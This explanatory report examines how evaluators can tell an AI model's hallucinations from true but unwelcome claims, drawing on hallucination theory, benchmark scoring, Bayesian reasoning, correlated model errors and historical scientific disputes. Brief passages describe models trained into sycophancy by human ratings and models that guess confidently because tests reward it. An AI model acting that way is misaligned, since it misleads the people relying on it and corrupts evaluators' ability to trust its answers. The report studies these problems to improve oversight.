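# Can we tell a hallucinating model from one that is right and unwelcome? Verifying AI claims that humans cannot yet check

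## Why can a false answer and an unwelcome true one look the same?

A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of its answers are false. For most of the short history of these systems, people could find the false answers by asking someone who knew the subject or by using an answer key. That works as long as the checker knows more than the model. When the model knows more, some of its true answers will look like mistakes to the checker, who needs a way to tell them from the real mistakes.

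A false answer and an unwelcome true one can look the same to someone whose own belief is mistaken. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. DeepSeek's chatbot invented "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The paper gives the correct answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain, an association for people who work in film and television. Suppose the person judging these two answers is sure that PGGB is an investment fund, as Claude, another of the chatbots, wrongly said. Both answers contradict that belief, and both are specific and show no sign of doubt, so the judge would reject the true answer along with the invented one.

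When a web search can settle a question, a reader can tell a false answer from an unwelcome true one in seconds. But there is nothing to look up for a new proof or a prediction about a drug that nobody has tried.

### Two ways to misjudge a claim

A *hallucination* is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as true. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued for "confabulation" instead, but "hallucination" remains the common term. An *evaluator* is anyone or anything that judges the output, such as a person, a panel, an answer key or a weaker model. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, which must be established independently of the model and the evaluator's opinion.

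An *unwelcome claim* is one that evaluators resist because it conflicts with what they believe or want, or because they can't follow it. Such a claim can be true or false. For example, a proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that much other work in computer science depends on, would be unwelcome whether or not it was sound. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

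Truth and acceptance can come apart, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Evaluator accepts the claim | Evaluator rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct acceptance | Rejected truth: the knowledge goes unused, and the model may learn to withhold it |
| **Claim is false** | Accepted error: the falsehood passes into whatever people build on it | Correct rejection |

The harm from accepting a false answer depends on how people use it. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. The harm from rejecting a true answer is harder to see, because people seldom recheck answers they have rejected. If nobody tries a recommended repair or treatment, there is no record that rejecting it was a mistake.

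Developers also tune models on human ratings, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that this induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users. If raters mark down true answers they dislike, the tuning pushes the model towards what they already believe, and they then see fewer answers that might correct them.

An evaluator always knows whether they accepted or rejected a claim (the column of the table), but often doesn't know whether the claim is true (the row). A stricter evaluator accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones, and a more lenient evaluator does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of misjudgement, the evaluator needs evidence that differs between true and false claims, which a fluent, confident tone does not provide.

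### Why the false answers are so fluent

A language model learns the distribution of text during a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model would come out of this stage producing errors even if every sentence it had learned from were true.

The argument compares two jobs: writing a valid statement, and looking at a finished statement to decide whether it is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because anyone can turn a model that writes into one that judges. Look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and call the statement valid if that probability exceeds a threshold. Then test this makeshift judge on a mixture, half of it true statements drawn from the source of the training text and half of it errors picked at random. The result is a lower limit on the model's own errors:

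error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration.

The factor of two follows from the choice of threshold, 1/|E|. If the judge passes a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement made up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model will write it at least twice as often as it appeared there. The judge can also fail true statements when the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model still places about as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. True statements below the threshold can account for only a little of that probability,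 at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be on false statements.

For example, when a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, with no pattern to separate them. The judge can do little better than chance, and a model that names a date will nearly always name a wrong one. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once can be used to estimate how many are missing from the text altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that occur once. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, we should expect false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The bound is rough because of correction terms, which by their formula lower it by about one percentage point with a billion training examples and about twelve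 with a million, before any allowance for miscalibration. The result is therefore informative only for large training sets.

False and true answers look alike largely because a model can learn the form of an answer without learning the fact. Spelling, grammar and date formats recur constantly in the training text, so the model learns them well, but it may never have learned a particular date. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01" in three attempts. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong, but each had the same form as the right answer.

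Rarity does not explain every error. Authors, publishers and libraries mention the same books and articles repeatedly, so by this reasoning invented references should be uncommon. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they are a prominent kind of hallucination, and suggest that the network may represent such titles poorly. Some models also fail at tasks that follow a clear rule. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The related model R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answered 1. A false step in a long mathematical argument is probably more like the miscounted letters than the missing birthday, and the theory gives no figure like the 20% for errors of that kind.

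The theorem applies to pretrained models that are calibrated, so it doesn't mean that AI will always hallucinate either. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why the guessing persists

Several methods used after pretraining reduce errors by getting a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise an unsure model's score.

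Suppose two models take an exam of 100 questions, and both can answer 60 correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The other guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time, and on average gives 10 more correct answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Points deducted per wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

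If a test deducts L points per error, a guess with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)L points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is zero with no deduction, 50% with a one-point deduction and 75% with a three-point deduction. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

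In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how a remedy fares under such marking. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. But with one point off for each error, its average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the models were told to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

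This is good evidence that the incentive exists and rewards the wrong behavior. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in a finished model comes from the incentive, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under the two kinds of marking.

### How often current models hallucinate

Some testers now deduct points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. The first edition had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. It is the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions, where the model could have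 declined or given a partial answer.

The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), was released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of all its responses were wrong. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two times in three. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means about 59% of its responses were right and under 5% were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 resembles the guesser in the example above, and Gemini 4 Carbon resembles the cautious model. Which of them is better depends on how much harm an error would do.

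Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate alone proves little, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. On the earlier edition, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Questions with no true answer give a cleaner measure of hallucination because nobody can dispute the answer key. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 nonexistent species of microbe and were allowed to reply "NA". Any classification was therefore a hallucination, and rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The models named in the results, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, are no longer the newest, but the range shows that models that write equally fluently can differ greatly in how often they make things up.

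The evaluator's beliefs can affect such measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI also counts how often the model repeats the flagged statement. But users can flag a true statement because it seems wrong to them. Unless someone checks the statement against ground truth, a model that repeats it is counted as repeating an error.

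### What stops an evaluator from checking

A recall test has an answer key, at least in principle. Without one, checking can fail for four different reasons.

The argument for a claim may be too long to read. A competent mathematician might find each step of a proof easy, but if the proof runs to several thousand pages, nobody will get through it. Checking it requires a machine that verifies every step, or a way of sampling passages that is likely to expose a hidden error.

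A claim may also need expertise that nobody present has, as when an editor who reads only English has to check a translation into Tamil. The editor can find an expert or, failing that, have a second model argue against the claim until the disagreement narrows to a point the editor can judge.

Sometimes the data needed to check an answer do not exist yet. If a model predicts that an untested compound will slow a tumour's growth, the evaluator should record the prediction and then run the experiment.

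Some claims have no agreed test. Two historians can disagree about whether a war would have broken out under a different foreign minister, and neither may be able to name a document that would change the other's mind. In such cases, the parties can try to agree on criteria before anyone sees the model's answer. If they can't, they should leave the claim open.

Real cases often combine these obstacles. A long proof in a narrow field is both too long and too specialised, and even if a machine checks its steps, someone still has to confirm that it proves the theorem people meant. One remedy also cannot replace another. For example, even the best pharmacologists cannot supply the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

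## How much should surprise, or agreement between models, change our belief?

When nobody can check a claim yet, the evaluator's one piece of evidence is that the model made it. How much weight that deserves depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how likely the model would be to make it if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

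### What a single assertion is worth

Suppose a model announces that a result accepted by the experts in some field is wrong. The *prior* is the probability that an evaluator gives to a claim before taking the model's assertion into account. Say it is 1% here, or odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the model would make this claim 90% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 90/5, or 18. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

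posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that the model is right are then 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 accepted results, 100 are wrong, and the model flags 90 of those. The other 9,900 are right, but the model also flags 5% of them, or 495. So of the 585 results it flags, 90 are wrong.

The answer depends heavily on the 5% false-claim rate. If that rate were 0.1%, the model would make about 10 false announcements instead of 495, and its claim would be about 90% likely to be true. If the rate stayed at 5% but the model caught every mistaken consensus instead of nine in ten, the probability that the claim is true would rise only from 15% to 17%.

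| Prior | Posterior if the false-assertion rate is 5% | Posterior if the false-assertion rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |

A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to how often it falsely announces a refutation. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly and falsely announces a refutation once in a thousand opportunities. Another answers 99% correctly but falsely announces a refutation once in twenty, perhaps because its developers rewarded striking discoveries. A refutation announced by the first model deserves far more belief, even though that model is less accurate overall.

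The hallucination rates from recall tests don't give the rate of false refutations either, because they average over thousands of ordinary factual questions. To estimate it, an evaluator could give the model many accepted results that are certainly sound and count how often it claims to refute one. Even if the model made no false refutations, the evaluator would need about 3,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

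### Hume's miracles and Price's reply

Eighteenth-century philosophers had the same problem with human witnesses. David Hume argued in his essay "Of Miracles" that when someone reports a miracle, we should ask which is less probable: that the event happened, or that the witness is lying or mistaken. We should then "always reject the greater miracle". In his view, no report of a miracle had ever passed this test, because the laws of nature have no known exceptions, while lies and mistakes are common.

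On one reading, Hume's maxim is Bayes' rule in words. In the worked example, the model rightly rejects the consensus in 90 cases and wrongly rejects it in 495. A mistake is therefore the lesser miracle, and we should disbelieve the model. With the lower error rate, 90 of its rejections are right and 10 are wrong, so we should believe it. The philosopher John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, considers the maxim trivial once it is made this precise, though *Hume, miracles, and probabilities* answers him with a different interpretation.

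Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, read Hume differently, as saying that we should compare the improbability of the event with how often witnesses are wrong in general. According to Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Price wrote roughly half of Thomas Bayes's famous essay, partly to refute Hume on miracles.

A lottery example shows what is wrong with the comparison Price attacked. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number once in a thousand draws. The chance that any particular ticket won is one in a million, much smaller than the chance of a misprint, so by that comparison we should disbelieve the newspaper every time. But a misprint could have produced any of the 999,999 losing numbers, so the chance of a misprint producing this particular number is only about one in a billion. The report is therefore 99.9% likely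 to be right, which is the newspaper's usual accuracy.

Price concluded that an event's prior improbability does not weaken testimony that it happened. In one of his examples, a die shows a particular face twice in two throws, and the odds against this are 35 to 1. Price says that if a witness who is right half the time reports this result, the chance that it happened is even. That is correct if the witness names one of the 36 possible results and, when wrong, is equally likely to name each of the 35 incorrect ones.

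Price's other example works less well. A witness who is right ten times for every error reports that someone succeeded in an undertaking, when the odds against success were a hundred to one. Price still puts the odds at ten to one in favour of success. But the witness can report only success or failure, so any error about a failure produces a report of success. If the witness is equally reliable about successes and failures, Bayes' rule puts the odds of success at one to ten, a probability of about 9%.

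Price answers that our experience of testimony already includes many reports of improbable events that proved true. Ten to one would be the correct odds if ten in every eleven reports of unlikely successes had been right, but a record drawn from ordinary reports doesn't support those odds.

In the worked example, Price's rule would leave the likelihood ratio of 18 unreduced and give the claim a 95% probability, when the correct figure is 15%. "The accepted result is wrong" is a yes-or-no claim, like the success of the undertaking. An AI's answer to an open question can be closer to the lottery. If a model derives a 12-digit number and a later calculation confirms it, luck is a poor explanation, because the model could have given so many wrong numbers. This reasoning fails when one wrong answer is especially likely.

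### Do surprising results hold up less often?

If the prior matters, surprising findings should fail to replicate more often than unsurprising ones with equally strong evidence. Replications in psychology can test this. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported repeats of 100 studies from three journals, using the original materials where possible. The effect was statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats.

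More surprising effects replicated less often. The rank correlation between how surprising an effect was and whether its replication reached significance was −0.244, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was −0.241 when the replication teams judged for themselves whether they had reproduced the effect. It was weaker on two other measures, at −0.181 for the combined estimate of the effect's size and −0.113 for whether the original size fell within the range that the replication supported.

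The correlation of −0.244 is modest. It accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ranks, and these figures don't adjust for the possibility that surprising studies had weaker evidence to begin with. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better. It is usually measured by the P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Of the studies with a P value below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a P value above 0.04. The original team's experience and expertise had almost no relation to success (−0.072). An evaluator would therefore have learned more from the evidence for a finding than from the reputation of the team that reported it.

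A significance test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If it would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 18, the same as the model's announcement. But that ratio assumes a single test, reported whatever its result, and researchers may run several and publish the one that worked. The Open Science Collaboration considers such selective reporting a plausible reason why effects in the original studies were, on average, twice as large as those in the repeats.

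Selection can do the same to an AI's claims. Suppose a developer runs a model 50 times on an accepted result and publishes any run that claims to refute it. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a false refutation, 50 runs have about a 4.9% chance of producing at least one. A claim that would have been 90% likely to be true after a single run is now only about 17% likely, even if the 50 runs were certain to find a real refutation if one existed. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many runs the developer made.

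### When a second model agrees

Price also thought that Hume had underrated the force of several witnesses. As *The True Title of Bayes’s Essay* (2013) recounts, he argued that independent reports can establish a very improbable event even if each witness is fallible. For witnesses of equal reliability, Earman derives a formula that has a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)^N

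Here N is the number of witnesses, p is the probability that each reports the event if it happened, and q is the probability that each reports it if it did not happen. In the running example, p/q is 18. If a second, independent model makes the same claim, the odds increase by another factor of 18, which raises the probability from 15% to about 77%.

The witnesses need not be reliable in the ordinary sense. Even if each would report a nonexistent event 60% of the time, enough reports would make the event nearly certain, provided each witness would report a real event more often than that. If they would report real and nonexistent events equally often, even a million reports would not change the probability of the event. If they would report nonexistent events more often, each additional report would make the event less likely.

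All this assumes that the witnesses are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. Earman doubts that this holds for people who say that aliens abducted them. Many draw similar pictures of their captors, and he takes the similarity as evidence of what they have seen on television. He still gives alien visits a prior above zero, because with a prior of zero no evidence could ever change his mind.

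Language models can make the same mistakes because they learn from many of the same texts. Suppose a second model repeats the first model's claim 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 15% to about 21%. The same caution applies if two laboratories announce the same refutation, and even more if one model gives the same answer twice.

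*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat each other's errors. It compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
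|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The 60% from HELM covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't go straight into the calculation above. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors. Agreement would then raise our 15% to about 35%.

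Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more attractive than others, and two models might choose the same one without having learned it from a common source. The cause makes little difference to an evaluator, since either one makes the second model's agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and size. If that trend holds, the most accurate models, which an evaluator would most like to consult, are also the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

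In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The key model overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger ones by marking their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. A claim that only the best model gets right would fail this kind of check.

### Choosing a model that errs differently

An evaluator could try to find a second model with different weaknesses. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to do this without seeing inside the models. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Then they compressed the answers of each pair of models, separately and together, as in a zip file. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share more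 patterns. They also compared the answers with scrambled copies, so that they could subtract the similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.

They then gave the models ten different benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, corrected so that a score of zero means no more often than chance. The score was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in *meaning* barely changed the score, which went from 0.141 to 0.139. Two models can evidently phrase an answer differently, or give different opinions on an open question, and still make the same mistakes.

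The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks after Tieman and Markou allowed for ability and similarity of meaning, but on six the uncertainty range included zero. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that a panel chosen this way would catch more false claims.

Disagreement from a second model can also help detect errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and then gave the answer to a second model. They measured how improbable each successive word or part of a word was according to the second model, and took high average improbability as a warning of error. The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

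The experiment used seven small open models from five families, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Each method was graded by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so a coin toss would get 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The advantage was smallest on school arithmetic, at 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

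Having the second model work out its own answer was much better for arithmetic. When the two models' accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, disagreement between their answers scored 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the method that uses less compute. Asking the second model whether the first was right worked poorly, scoring only 0.52 on MMLU.

The results also show that one model's surprise can be a poor guide to another's answers when both share the same gaps. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, Qwen's surprise scored 0.42, worse than a coin toss. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions.

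In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. In the problem this report addresses, the checker is less accurate than the model it checks. A weaker model may well assign an answer low probability because the answer is wrong, but it may also do this because its training didn't cover the correct answer. High surprise from such a model gives an evaluator a reason to investigate the answer, but would be a poor reason to reject it.

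### When the minority is right

If many people or models make the same mistake, a majority vote can select the wrong answer. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" method to get around this. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, even if it is in the minority.

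Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. Suppose 65% answer yes, because only 35% know about Harrisburg, and that 90% would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital. Suppose also that voters know what percentage would answer yes in each case, and that before consulting their own memories they consider the two cases equally likely.

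Those who lean towards "yes" will then expect about 80% of people to answer "yes". Those who lean towards "no" will expect about 71%, because they realise that many others will be misled by the famous city. The average prediction is about 76%, but only 65% actually vote "yes". "No" therefore gets 35% of the vote when voters expected 24%, which makes it surprisingly popular, and the method selects it although it lost the vote by almost two to one.

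The method works because each voter's prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 65%, the shares that yes would get in the two possible worlds. Yes actually gets 65%, so its share falls below the average prediction unless every voter is already certain of the answer.

The method fails when the people who are wrong predict the vote better than the people who are right. Suppose 10% of a group believe a false rumour. They know that most people reject it, and expect 12% to agree with them. The other 90% have barely heard of it and expect 2% to believe it. The method selects the rumour because its actual vote, 10%, is higher than the average prediction of 3%. The method also can't find a correct answer that nobody gives, or help when all the voters have copied the same source.

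The surprisingly popular method has so far produced unimpressive results with language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) compared ways of combining the answers of eight models and found that, with rare exceptions, three new methods beat both majority voting and the surprisingly popular method. It also describes the surprisingly popular method as weaker in theory than majority voting.

*Peer prediction* uses a related idea to score the participants themselves. An honest, informative answer should help someone predict what other informed participants will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a version of this to language models, in which an "expert" tries to predict one model's answer with the help of another's. If seeing model A's answer raises the probability the expert gives to model B's actual answer from 40% to 80%, A earns credit. The scoring doesn't require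 anyone to know the correct answer, and the paper presents the method as resistant to deception, even by models stronger than their supervisors.

But a shared mistake can be predictable too. If A and B have learned the same false statement, A's answer will help the expert predict B's very well. A model that has found something new may be at a disadvantage, because its answer does little to help the expert predict the answers of models that haven't found it.

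## What separated rejected truths from rejected errors in the past?

People had to judge claims they could not check long before language models existed, and we now know who was right in many of those disputes. If the true claims differed from the false ones in some way people could have seen at the time, evaluators could look for the same difference in an AI's claims. Comparing claims that looked alike at first but turned out differently is more useful than studying a single neglected genius, whose story leaves out all the neglected people who were wrong.

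### One astronomer and two unseen planets

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made one claim of each kind. In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Observers in Paris made only a brief search, so he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. As *The History of Astrometry* (2012) recounts, Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on 23 September 1846, their first night of looking, within one degree of the predicted position.

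In 1859, Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, and he found it moved 38 arcseconds per century further than the known planets could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) He suggested that a planet inside Mercury's orbit was responsible, and named it Vulcan. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, then reported seeing a small body cross the Sun. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), Le Verrier examined the doctor's instruments and questioned him in detail before telling the Academy of Sciences about the sighting in January 1860.

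Vulcan does not exist. Emmanuel Liais, an astronomer in Brazil, said he had been watching the Sun at the same time as Lescarbault and had seen nothing. Others reported sightings, and Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced. But Mercury's extra motion was real. Simon Newcomb recalculated it in 1882 as 42.95 arcseconds per century. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* describes how some astronomers kept looking for hidden matter while others tried to modify the law of gravity. Einstein's general relativity explained the motion in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's claim.

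Le Verrier predicted Neptune and Vulcan by the same method, and he was already famous for Neptune when he proposed Vulcan. An evaluator therefore couldn't have used his method or his reputation to tell which planet was real. The two claims differed in how easily they could be shown to be false. For Neptune, he named a spot in the night sky where anyone with a good telescope could look. Vulcan would nearly always be lost in the Sun's glare, and believers could blame a failed search on bad luck or a slightly wrong orbit.

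### A prediction that was meant to refute the theory

In 1818, Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the French Academy of Sciences with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed light consists of particles. He worked out from Fresnel's mathematics that a small round disc should have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow, which he thought absurd. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from that centre, so waves passing the edge would arrive there in step and reinforce each other. If light consisted of particles travelling in straight lines, the centre would be dark.

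François Arago, another of the judges, did the experiment and saw the spot. Fresnel won the prize in 1819.

The experiment had an unusually high likelihood ratio, because the spot was nearly certain if the wave theory was right and there was almost no reason to expect it otherwise. Fresnel hadn't noticed this consequence, so he could not have adjusted his theory to produce it. The spot, which Poisson had derived to refute the theory, was therefore much better evidence for it than any example Fresnel could have chosen. An evaluator who distrusts a claimant's reasoning can sometimes do the same by deriving and checking a consequence the claimant never mentioned.

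### Two discoveries and two mistakes

In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, concluded that his colleagues were carrying a deadly fever from autopsies to women in childbirth. The year before, 11.4% of mothers had died in the clinic that trained doctors, compared with 2.8% in the clinic that trained midwives, who did no autopsies. Semmelweis made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of handwashing, about 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic.

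Many leading doctors still rejected Semmelweis's explanation. It didn't fit their theories of disease, and it meant that doctors had been killing their patients. Semmelweis also couldn't say what the "cadaverous particles" on doctors' hands were, and he made matters worse by waiting until 1861 to publish a full account. Most of the profession accepted the idea only some three decades after the handwashing began, after Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister made germs a credible cause of infection.

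Dan Shechtman had a similar reception in 1982, when he passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons produced a pattern of spots that looked the same when rotated by a tenth of a turn. Crystals were supposed to consist of one unit repeated at regular intervals, and no such arrangement can have that symmetry. The head of his research group asked him to leave. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, insisted that the specimens were ordinary crystals grown together at angles.

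Shechtman and three colleagues published the result in 1984. Other laboratories soon made the alloy and saw the same pattern, and by 1987 researchers had grown specimens large enough to examine with X-rays. Crystallographers changed their official definition of a crystal in the early 1990s, about ten years after the discovery, but Pauling never accepted these "quasicrystals".

René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation in 1903. He detected his "N-rays" by judging whether a faint spark or a glowing screen became slightly brighter. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect too, but several prominent physicists abroad could not. In 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Blondlot kept reporting the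 same measurements. After Wood published his account, few people outside Nancy took N-rays seriously.

Cold fusion collapsed even faster. In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their main evidence was unexplained heat. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby. A few laboratories reported partial confirmations in the first weeks, but some soon withdrew them. By May, careful attempts to repeat the experiment at Caltech and elsewhere had found nothing, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy called the evidence unpersuasive.

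Critics of cold fusion and critics of quasicrystals both objected that established theory ruled the result out, and only the critics of cold fusion were right. Early support was no better a guide to which results were true. N-rays, which turned out not to exist, had dozens of confirmations within a year, while Shechtman, who discovered quasicrystals, went two years without a published one.

### Ramanujan's theorems without proofs

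In all these cases, sceptics could test the claim without following how the claimant arrived at it. A mathematical theorem usually cannot be tested by experiment, so a claimant whose reasoning nobody can follow is much harder to judge.

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras who had largely taught himself mathematics. On 16 January 1913, he wrote to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge with about 120 theorems and no proofs, as *Life and work of the mathemagician Srinivasa Ramanujan* describes. According to *The Rogers–Ramanujan continued fraction* (2025), paper was expensive, so he did his working on a slate and kept only the results. That partly explains the missing proofs, but he also had "only the vaguest notion of mathematical proof", in the words of *Ramanujan's Thoughts from God* (2017).

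Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood spent two hours going through Ramanujan's letter. Hardy recognised some of the results and proved others with more trouble than he had expected. Some baffled him completely, but he decided that these must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He still asked Ramanujan for proofs, and he brought him to Cambridge.

Hardy's inference depends on how hard it was for a person to make up a formula that looked so deep. It would be weaker for a formula produced by a language model, because language models are good at imitating form.

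Even with Ramanujan, it would have failed on prime numbers. He thought he had an essentially exact formula for the number of primes below any given number, but Hardy and Littlewood showed that it was wrong. Hardy later explained that the formula would be right only if the Riemann zeta function had no complex zeros. It has infinitely many, but Ramanujan had not learned the branch of mathematics that deals with them. Many of his other results about primes were also false. Testing the formula on small numbers would not have exposed the problem, because it is extremely accurate for them.

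His notebooks took far longer to check than the letter. *And free lunch for all*, a review of Bruce Berndt's five-volume edition, reports that Berndt gave all his research time to them from May 1977 and examined 3,254 results, or roughly three a week for two decades. The great majority were correct. The exact error rate depends on what counts as an error, since some entries contain easily repaired slips and others hold only under conditions that Ramanujan left out. Even false results could be useful. *New pathways and connections in Number Theory and Analysis* (2016) develops new mathematics from two of his incorrect claims.

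People who checked Ramanujan's claims also made mistakes. In 1928, Geraldine Stanley published a paper meant to refute two of his assertions. *On some claims in Ramanujan's 'unpublished' manuscript* finds errors in her analysis that invalidate both refutations. That doesn't make his assertions true, but anyone who relied on her paper would have rejected them for a bad reason.

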